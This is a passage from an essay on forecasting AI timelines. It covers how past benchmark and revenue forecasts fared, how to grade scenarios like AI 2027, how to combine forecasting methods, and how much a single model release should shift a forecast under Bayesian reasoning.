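| OSWorld, basic computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

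The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. For SWE-bench Verified, it implied a gain of 16 points and AI gained only nine, although the predicted score looks close to the actual one. Some people answered before the organisers added the scores of OpenAI's o3 model, so they may have used 55% as their starting point. On Cybench, the median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points and AI gained 47. Some respondents had thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

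The forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The starting figure was partly out of date, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct start.

The survey also asked for probabilities, which need a different kind of score because a count of right and wrong predictions means little unless we know how likely each prediction was. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Being fully right 48% of the time would be excellent if the predictions were long shots, but poor if they were near certainties.

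The Brier score solves this by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average score is

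(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Three questions about one company's ratings are far too few to judge anyone, but the calculation shows how much one confident mistake costs. The third question accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total.

### Who underestimated AI

In October 2026, Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

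Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, were far too low on two benchmarks. Todd, a panellist, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above average, and AI scored 53% a year before that.

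One cause was a simple mistake about how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% and then doubles four more times, it reaches 64%, but someone who expects it to rise by two points each time would forecast 12%. Todd also didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons went out of date while the survey was still open. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

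The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was reasonable, since it implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's long-run trend. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. But the experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which suggests that they extended the old trend for a few months and then assumed it would nearly stop.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. They also haven't always underestimated progress in AI itself. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk article published after ChatGPT came out, found that the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had been "just right" overall about 32 milestones. But forecasters in a later Metaculus tournament with prize money underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis for Open Philanthropy.

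### The miss in mathematics

The median researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a Millennium Prize-class problem. According to VentureBeat, the median estimate in the 2023 survey was 22 years for an easier milestone, proving theorems good enough for a top journal.

AI passed both milestones in 2026. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and two organisations behind the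 proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

LEAP's experts had been less wrong. In 2025 their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their figure for 2040 as 60%. Todd, who expected faster progress on the benchmarks than most panellists did, put the chance by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

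A date that is 28 years too late may describe much the same belief as a probability of 10%, though it sounds worse. A researcher who thought success was equally likely each year, and 50% likely by 2054, would have given it about a 5% chance by November 2026. Events that people consider 5% or 10% likely do happen, so one such miss doesn't prove that the forecaster was unreasonable. Several misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they aren't separate pieces of evidence if one cause, such as better training for reasoning, explains the results in both mathematics and programming.

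### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario is easier to grade than a distribution because it describes what should have happened by each date. *AI 2027* is graded by its own forecasters, who turn each numerical prediction into a pace. If the scenario has revenue reaching some level after six months and it actually takes twelve, the pace is 50%.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the paper averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

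These differences affect the forecast. The scenario reaches full automation of coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, so the implied date is

April 2025 + 21 months / pace.

A pace of 65% gives December 2027, and 84% gives May 2027. The authors thought December 2027 was too early because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for this moved that estimate to mid-2028.

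By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable. One of the dropped predictions was especially inaccurate. The scenario had the SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

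The worst result in August was for public attention to AI, measured by an opinion poll that had hardly moved. Among the measures of AI itself, uplift had the slowest pace, at 17% in the February grading. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that most of this shortfall arose because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had believed that uplift was 1.2 in early 2025 and predicted it would reach 1.5, but now believe it started at 1.05 and has reached 1.25. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 of the expected 0.3 (17%) if measured from the old starting point, but by 0.2 (67%) if measured from the new one.

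Other measures caught up or moved ahead. The scenario has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion. The company's market value was behind schedule in February but roughly on schedule by spring. Even uplift may no longer be behind schedule. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply that AI was making algorithms improve about 2.6 times as fast by October.

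Kokotajlo and colleagues set the scenario in their most likely year, and their medians were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that they were too optimistic. If AGI arrives in the middle of 2027 in the scenario, Kokotajlo's median at the time, 2028, corresponds to a pace of about 70%, and Lifland's, 2031, to about 36%. So far, progress has been at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than Lifland's did.

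But the grade covers only the part of the forecast in which AI improves at a fairly ordinary rate. A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, the first about steady progress until early 2027 and the second about a huge leap as AI takes over most office work. A forecaster could get the first right and the second completely wrong.

### From nearby questions to distant dates

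The AI Digest survey provides a direct test of whether people who expect HLMI early or late make more accurate short-term forecasts. People who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

This result makes sense if the groups disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI explains that Erdil and Lifland differ largely on how much benchmark progress indicates progress toward HLMI. Two people who disagree about this could make identical forecasts for next year's benchmarks, and we then couldn't use the scores to tell whose long-range date was better.

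A breakthrough in mathematics can be a very misleading sign of progress toward HLMI. The 2023 survey's median date for HLMI was 2047, three years before its date for solving a problem of the Millennium Prize class, so researchers expected machines to outdo people at every ordinary task first. Instead, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that six leading models all fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the abilities that develop slowest, and a major success in the fastest one is little evidence about those.

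Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who is well calibrated on precise, short-term questions can be badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. Todd's correction for company leaders' forecasts is an example. Reading "six months" as six to 18 months has worked well. The same factor turns "two years" into two to six years, but nobody knows whether the factor stays the same over longer periods.

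Second Thoughts argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect obstacles will not differ much in their predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear earlier, though interpreting it will take care. Revenue may be an example. If benchmark scores mattered little in practice, we would not expect customers to have increased their spending almost fivefold in 2025, much more than even the early group expected. The most informative test would be a list of questions, agreed in advance, that the two sides answer differently. So far, they have mostly answered questions chosen for other reasons.

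### Mixing two distributions

Since the track records don't single out one method, a forecaster has to combine several. The usual way is to average the probabilities at each date, as Grace and colleagues do with survey answers, but with a weight for each method:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …, where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose method A, perhaps an extrapolation of capabilities, gives the event a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2035. Method B, perhaps a survey, gives the same chances by 2035, 2050 and 2090. Averaging the two with equal weights gives a probability of (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50% by 2035, so the combined median is 2035.

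The average of the two medians is 2039 or 2040. Averaging all the dates this way gives a 10% chance by 2031. But under A, the chance by 2031 is more than 60%, so someone who thinks A has an even chance of being right can't consistently give the event only 10%. The mixture gives about 34%.

The mixture also reflects the disagreement between the methods. Its 80% interval runs from about 2027 to about 2080, while the averaged dates run only from 2031 to about 2062. The median of 2035 is less useful than usual here, because it is late by method A's estimates and early by method B's. A person deciding what to do in the next three years would learn more from the mixture's roughly 25% probability of arrival by 2029.

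The same reasoning applies to individual forecasters. In the LEAP report, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The two parts add up:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters.

When the disagreement between experts is as large as the uncertainty within a typical expert's distribution, the combined distribution is √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as that expert's. Anyone who adopts one expert's distribution because it seems well argued should therefore widen it considerably, unless they have a good reason to trust that expert over the others.

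### Choosing the weights

The weights can move the median a long way. Drawing straight lines between the points given for A and B produces these dates:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Median of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | about 2031 |
| 60% | 40% | about 2033 |
| 50% | 50% | 2035 |
| 40% | 60% | about 2039 |
| 20% | 80% | about 2045 |

As weight shifts from A to B, the median moves slowly at first and quickly once B has most of the weight, because A concentrates its probability in a few years. Raising B's weight from 40% to 60% moves the median by six years.

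In principle, past results can set the weights. If an outcome occurs that A had given a 30% chance and B had given 10%, equal weights become 75% and 25%, and the median of the mixture moves from 2035 to about 2031. This update is justified only if the outcome tests the part of each method that produces the date. If both methods make the same short-term forecast, the weights don't change. For forecasts by people, Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much to favour knowledge of AI over skill at forecasting.

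The weights given to each method remain a matter of judgement, so a forecaster should publish the separate distributions as well as the mixture. Readers who trust surveys less can then change the weights. A forecaster can reasonably give more weight to methods that use current measurements for the next few years, and more to base rates and broad surveys for the long tail. But the forecaster should do this by adjusting the whole distribution, because switching methods at a particular date can produce a cumulative probability curve that jumps or even falls.

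### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between methods should make a forecaster more confident only to the extent that the methods could have disagreed. Suppose three methods each have a typical error of three years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of 1.7 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.8 years, hardly better than using one method. For n equally reliable methods whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other, the number of independent methods they are worth is

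n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is about 1.15 in this case.

Timelines share many inputs. Davidson's base rates and Cotra's biological anchors both relied on the same OpenAI study of image recognition to estimate how fast algorithms improve, though the methods otherwise seem very different. An error in that estimate made parts of both forecasts too slow. The forecasters also overlap. Lifland helped lead Samotsvety before joining the AI Futures Project, and Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, also wrote one of the main interpretations of METR's findings at Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives among forecasters and AI companies can produce errors in the same direction.

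In August 2026, Kokotajlo's three ways of dating the Automated Coder gave almost the same answer. The grading of *AI 2027* gave a fourth estimate of mid-2027, at 75% of the scenario's pace. He treated this as further support and moved his forecast one month earlier. Such a small change is suitably cautious because the grading also uses revenue, time horizons and uplift, so it is mostly a new way of interpreting the same data.

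A practical check is to change one shared input and recalculate every date. If assuming slower algorithmic progress moves all the dates by three years, their agreement is not evidence against a three-year error from that input. Agreement between methods with almost nothing in common, such as those based on bond prices and coding uplift, would be much stronger evidence.

### Allowing for mistakes in the models

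A mixture covers only the errors that make its methods differ. All of them could leave out the same obstacle, or the same shortcut.

Some forecasters respond by adjusting the date their model gives. In April 2025, the model behind *AI 2027* gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. He chose 2030 instead, mainly to allow for unknown problems, and in August 2026 he was glad that he had. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could also automate coding, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the model's date was too late, and moving it to 2030 increased the error.

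An unknown error is a better reason to widen a forecast than to shift it, because the error could make its dates too early or too late. A model can easily omit a step that takes time, such as collecting data or retraining, which is an argument for moving dates later. But models also omit discoveries, and underestimating algorithmic progress made Cotra's dates about 20 years too late.

Halstead's adjustment in August 2026 did mostly that. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The result is the same as giving the model 80% of the weight and giving the other 20% to a vaguer forecast, with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

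0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

Writing the adjustment this way makes it easier to criticise, because it separates the chance that the model is badly wrong from what the forecaster would believe if it is. A 20% chance of serious error seems low. Cotra's model and the one behind *AI 2027* are among the most closely examined in the field, yet critics or later data exposed mistakes in both that had shifted their forecasts by several years.

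## How much one model release should change a timeline

Forecasters have to revise their distributions often because AI companies keep releasing better models. Epoch AI lists twelve models that set a new record on its capabilities index, the ECI, between December 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A forecaster who moved their date three months earlier at each record would have moved it three years earlier in a year and a half. That would make sense only if the models kept being better than the forecaster had expected.

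### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a revision. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the release = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI is on a fast trend and a 70% chance that it is on a slow one, which is odds of 3 to 7. A new model then gets a result that is twice as likely on the fast trend. The odds become 6 to 7, so the probability of the fast trend rises to 6/13, or about 46%.

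If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 on the fast trend and 20% on the slow one, the forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2030 rises from 38% to 48%.

An impressive result can still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, METR's time horizons might double every four months, or the next doubling might take four months and each later one 10% less time than the last. After six months, the accelerating curve would be only 3% higher. METR (2026) said in a January note on the limits of the measure that the error bars on a horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Even a result at the top of that range would be only 1.17 times as likely on the accelerating curve, which would raise a 30% belief in acceleration to 33%.

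According to METR, the choice of curve can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thought that estimates of the 80% horizon already depended mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster can work out before a release what each possible result would do to the forecast. Suppose a strong release has a 60% chance on the fast trend and a 30% chance on the slow one, so that its overall chance is 39%. A strong release would raise the probability of the fast trend from 30% to 46%, and a weak one would lower it to about 20%. Weighted by how likely they are, the two results average out to

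0.39 × 46% + 0.61 × 20% ≈ 30%,

which is where the forecaster started. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

A forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold in the future. If they would move their forecast earlier after a strong model release, they must also move it later after a weak one.

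Yudkowsky's example of people who break the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In those trials, both fear and the lack of it counted as proof of guilt. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating a strong model as a sign that AGI is near and a weak one as a sign that the company is hiding something better.

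The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), after noticing that many people became more worried about AI each time they tried a new model. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate should therefore already be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

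Carlsmith suspects that many people in this position would give a much lower number, because a model they can only imagine frightens them less than one they can use. The same thing can happen with timelines when forecasters expect a capable model but wait for its release before changing their estimate.

The rule also limits how likely a forecast is to rise sharply. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should think there is at most a 1 in 8 chance that they will ever raise it to 40%.

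The rule applies to probabilities, and the median date can move in a predictable direction without any mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't arrived already, with a median wait of five years. If a year passes without AGI, the median date moves a year later, which the forecaster could have predicted with 87% confidence. The probability of AGI by the original median date also falls, from 50% to 43%. The 13% chance that AGI would arrive during the year, which would have raised that probability to 100%, balances this fall.

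### Only the surprise should move the date

A release should therefore move the date only to the extent that it was surprising. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about news events in *Against learning from dramatic events* (2024). Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely: that laboratory leaks have a 33% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade, and that they have a 10% chance. If a leak does cause a pandemic, their estimate for the next decade should rise only from about 21% to 27.5%, because they already took the possibility seriously.

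An on-trend release should change the forecast date very little. It usually makes the date slightly earlier, because the forecaster had given some probability to the trend stalling and now knows that it didn't stall this time. If AGI needs three more on-trend generations of models and each has a 90% chance of being on trend, the chance of getting all three is 73%. After the first arrives on schedule, that chance rises to 81%.

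This example shows how to calculate the effect of a surprise. Its numbers are invented, though the growth rate matches the one Epoch AI has measured on the ECI since September 2024. A forecaster believes that an index of AI capability is rising 14 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3 points a year. A new model's score can also differ from the trend, with a standard deviation of 3 points, because of test error or because the model is unusually good or bad. After half a year, the forecaster expects a gain of 7 points, but a new model gains 12.

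The extra 5 points could mean that the trend is faster than the forecaster believed, or they could be noise. Uncertainty of 3 points a year about the trend amounts to 1.5 points over half a year. The share of the surprise to credit to the trend is

1.5² / (1.5² + 3²) = 2.25 / 11.25 = 0.2.

The forecaster attributes a fifth of the 5-point surprise, or 1 point, to faster growth and treats the other 4 points as luck. An extra point in half a year is 2 points a year, so the growth estimate rises from 14 to 16 points a year.

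Suppose the threshold is 40 points above the level the forecaster had expected AI to reach by now. At the old rate of 14 points a year, it was about 2.9 years away. The underlying level now seems to be 1 point higher than expected, so 39 points remain, which will take about 2.4 years at the new rate of 16 points a year. The release has therefore moved the date about five months earlier. Someone who drew a line through the last two scores would expect to cover the remaining 35 points at 24 points a year, reaching the threshold in less than a year and a half.

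The result depends on how sure the forecaster was of the trend and how noisy the scores are:

| Uncertainty about the trend (points a year) | Noise in one score | Share credited to the trend | New growth estimate | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 69% | 20.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 8% | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3% | 14.3 | 2.8 |

If the model had gained exactly 7 points, the growth estimate would have stayed at 14, but its standard deviation would have fallen from 3 to 2.7. The 80% range for the wait would have narrowed from 2.2–3.9 years to 2.3–3.8 years. If the model had gained only 2 points, the growth estimate would have fallen to 12 and the wait would have risen to 3.4 years.

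The same release can move two people's estimates in opposite directions. Someone who had expected 30 points a year would have expected a gain of 15, so a gain of 12 should lower their estimate to 28.8 if their uncertainty is the same. This is one reason to be careful about copying another forecaster's reaction to a model without knowing what they expected.

A second surprise would count for much more than the first. If another model comes out six months later and scores 10 points above the original trend, the growth estimate rises to almost 20, but if it returns to the original trend, the estimate falls to about 15. METR likewise considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the horizon of any one model.

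The 4 points that the forecaster attributed to luck might instead be a one-time improvement that later models keep, with no change in the pace of progress. The remaining 35 points would then take 2.5 years at 14 points a year, nearly the same as before. The two interpretations differ more for distant thresholds. If the threshold were 100 points away, a faster trend would reach it in 6.2 years and a one-time improvement in 6.8.

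### What to check first

Before using this formula, a forecaster should check what they expected, how precise the score is, how the model was tested and at what cost, whether its developer tuned it to the benchmark, how long it has been since the last release, and what the company has not released.

Forecasters should write down what they expect, with a range, before the release. Otherwise they tend to judge a model by how it feels to use. Carlsmith caught himself doing this when a paper described 25 AI agents living in a simulated town. He took more seriously the idea that our world is a simulation, even though he had been confident for some time that somebody would build such a town. Greenblatt did better in August 2025, when he compared the year's progress with a specific result he had earlier thought plausible.

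Measurement error is often larger than the improvement that makes the news. Ten of the twelve ECI records listed by Epoch AI beat the previous record by less than 3 points, which is roughly the margin of error on the newest models. The highest score also tends to be too high, because among similar models, the one with the largest upward error usually ranks first. If three companies have equally good models and each score has an independent 90% margin of 3 points, the best of the three scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

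Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia, a website that charts the index, says this can shift earlier scores by a few points. A new score should therefore be compared with old scores from the same version of the index.

Time horizons are even more sensitive to the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a separate test, METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The few real failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and the flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

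METR also estimates that correcting errors in the human completion times might reduce that model's measured horizon by 25% to 40%, though it is very unsure of this. For comparison, a 20% longer horizon represents only about one month of progress when horizons double every four months. In its January note, METR saw little sense in caring about leads of that size.

A model's score depends partly on the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Before each evaluation, METR tries different versions of this software on a small set of practice tasks. It also checks whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. Better software or a bigger budget might have raised the old model's score too, so the fairest comparison uses the same software and the same spending per task for both models. If the new model scores higher only when ten times as much is spent on it, part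 of the gain comes from the spending, and the forecaster should record that part as a change in what people are willing to pay.

Companies can also tune a model to a benchmark, sometimes without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, that METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model on similar problems could have lengthened the measured horizon considerably.

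One check is to leave out the public tasks. When METR did this, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven. That is about three months of progress at four months per doubling. Nearly all of the drop came from a few code-optimisation tasks, which this model is especially good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

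A single score can hide which ability improved. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it was behind Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering. The software engineering result matters more for forecasting the Automated Coder.

The time since the last release determines how large a gain to expect. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the previous ECI record by 2.0 points after 104 days, when a trend of 14 points a year predicts 4.0. Sixteen days later, o3 beat that record by 2.4 points, when the trend predicts 0.6. Taken separately, the releases suggest a slowdown and then a leap, but together they gained 4.4 points in 120 days, close to the 4.6 the trend predicts. Forecasters who revise their dates only when a record falls also miss the evidence from months without a new record.

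Finally, the best public model may not be the best model that exists. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, or release a cheaper one and keep the best for its own use. After GPT-5 came out, a reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that OpenAI might have wanted a small model that was cheap to run, or might have wanted to avoid alarming the public. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public and sometimes skips important models, so its graph is an incomplete record of the frontier.

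Such explanations make a weak release less informative, but they don't turn it into evidence for the fast trend. Suppose the chance of a strong release is only 40% on the fast trend, because the company might hold back its best model, and 10% on the slow trend. A weak release should still lower the probability of the fast trend from 30% to 22%.

### When one release deserves a large revision

A release can break a trend so clearly that noise is no longer a plausible explanation. The formula in the worked example doesn't account for this, because it attributes a fifth of any surprise to the trend, however large. A forecaster can fix this by adding a second hypothesis, for example a 2% chance that someone has found a much better method, in which case the new model would score about 15 points above expectation, give or take 5.

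| Points above expectation | Chance of a much better method, after the release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 15 | 99.7% |

A surprise of 5 points is evidence against a breakthrough, because ordinary noise explains it better. A surprise of 15 points should make the forecaster almost certain that something has changed. The revision grows very quickly between 5 and 15 points, and so does the error that a faulty score would cause, so checking the score matters most for the largest surprises. It also helps to look for the same break in other data. Epoch AI used four measures and many models when it tested whether AI progress had accelerated.

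Forecasters should also make a large revision when a model does something their own argument ruled out. Suppose someone expects AGI to be far away because they think language models can't do a certain kind of reasoning. Under their theory, the next model has a 1% chance of doing it, and under a rival theory it has a 30% chance. If the model succeeds, the odds of the rival theory relative to theirs are multiplied by 30. Alexander makes exceptions to his advice for events that someone thought nearly impossible and for events that reveal a flaw in their model of the world.

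Forecasters will find it easier to be honest about how much a release should change their timelines if they name the decisive results in advance. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described having a set of such "trip wires", the last of which went off when Minerva, a language model, turned out to be good at mathematics. But a result should change a forecast only as far as the forecast relied on the doubt that the result removed. Someone who had doubted that language models could do mathematics or manage a long project would still have the second reason to expect a late date.

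A release can also change the forecast by showing that the milestone requires less capability than the forecaster assumed, which lowers the threshold without changing the trend. In the worked example, lowering the threshold by 10 points brings the date forward by almost nine months, more than the surprisingly high score did. Kokotajlo made this kind of change after using Claude Opus 4.6.

The threshold can also rise. If a forecaster assumed that a model with a certain score could do an employee's work, and a model reaches that score but can't, the threshold must be higher. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work gave forecasters a reason to consider raising it. People who follow benchmarks closely may miss this kind of evidence, because it comes from watching what a model can and can't do in real work.

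### Whether to "update all the way"

Many forecasters have moved their dates earlier several times in a row. In a tweet that Carlsmith quotes, the AI researcher Connor Leahy advises people in this position to "just update all the way, bro". In other words, if they can see where their forecast is heading, they should adopt that date now instead of moving a little closer to it with each new model.

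Conservation of expected evidence seems to support this, since a forecaster who expects to be at 80% on average next year should be at 80% today. But *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that a long series of small changes in one direction can be rational. The forecaster may have expected either a small change in that direction or, with much lower probability, a large change in the other.

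Suppose the next four major releases each have a 10% chance of showing that progress has stalled. If one does, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20%. If all four are on trend, it is 80%. The forecast today should be 59%, and it should rise to 64%, 69%, 74% and finally 80% as each release arrives on trend. Each increase has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier releases were on trend, and the chance of all four is 66%. Forecasting 80% today would still be wrong, because it would ignore the 34% chance that a release shows progress has stalled and the forecast drops to 20%.

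The advice is right if nothing could have moved the forecast later. A forecaster can test this by asking which results from the last few models would have pushed the date back, and by how much. If no realistic result would have, the gradual revisions were a mistake, and the forecaster was probably waiting to see things they already expected. The advice is also right if the forecast depended on one specific obstacle that a model has now overcome.

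The size of the total change matters too. In the example, the forecast rises by about a third. If it had risen from 5% to 80% while every release was on trend, the first number would probably have been much too low, because under Carlsmith's limit the forecaster should have given such a rise at most a 1 in 16 chance.

A steady trend can also mean that a forecaster has already gone too far. One commenter on the reply describes a person who becomes a little more convinced of something each time another expert announces that they now believe it. If all the experts changed their minds because of the same evidence, the person has counted it many times and should go part of the way back. A new model creates the same risk, because a week of enthusiastic posts may all be reactions to one improvement. Another commenter objected that nobody can know where "all the way" is until the revisions have stopped.

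Outsiders usually can't tell from the dates alone whether a forecaster has been too slow to update. A forecaster whose dates keep getting earlier could have kept ignoring obvious evidence, or could have correctly given a slowdown a reasonable chance and then not seen one. Distinguishing these cases requires the forecaster's written expectations or the records of many forecasters on many questions.

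Sometimes a forecaster reconsiders after a release and finds that the old estimate was wrong. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of the risk from AI soon after publishing it, and he isn't sure that new evidence justified the change. He advises people in this position to say "oops" and adopt the better number, even if no single model could justify such a large revision. They should record the change as a correction, so that nobody later attributes it to the release.

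## What forecasters changed after releases in 2025 and 2026

Few forecasters say what they expect from a model before it comes out, so outsiders can properly check only a few forecast revisions. Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project have left some of the fullest records of their revisions. Both moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

### GPT-5, August 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was plausible because companies might greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get much larger training runs to work. Such progress might have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours and a Cybench score of 75% to 80% by August. Instead, Greenblatt saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, but no very large jump. Even this faster growth might have been a one-time gain from o3.

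He cut his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He moved half of the ten percentage points he took from the years before 2029 to the next four years, and the other half to later dates or never.

A fall from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53. That is reasonable if the very fast progress had a 50% chance of appearing by August in futures where automation arrives before 2029, and a 5% chance in other futures. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. The probability for 2033 fell less because AI had kept improving steadily after GPT-4, which made an early plateau less likely.

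Greenblatt also explained why 2029 had become difficult. He gave a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because that would require task horizons to double every 96 days and he expected them to double every 170 days. After that milestone, he thought automating research engineering would take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research would take another three to 18 months.

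When a reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model, Greenblatt replied in the comments on Redwood Research's blog that most of the evidence came from the whole year's progress, and that GPT-5 was only the prompt for writing it up. People who moved their dates because GPT-5 itself disappointed them had a weaker case. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) notes that the model was exactly on the existing capability trend, although the public thought it was a flop.

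### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

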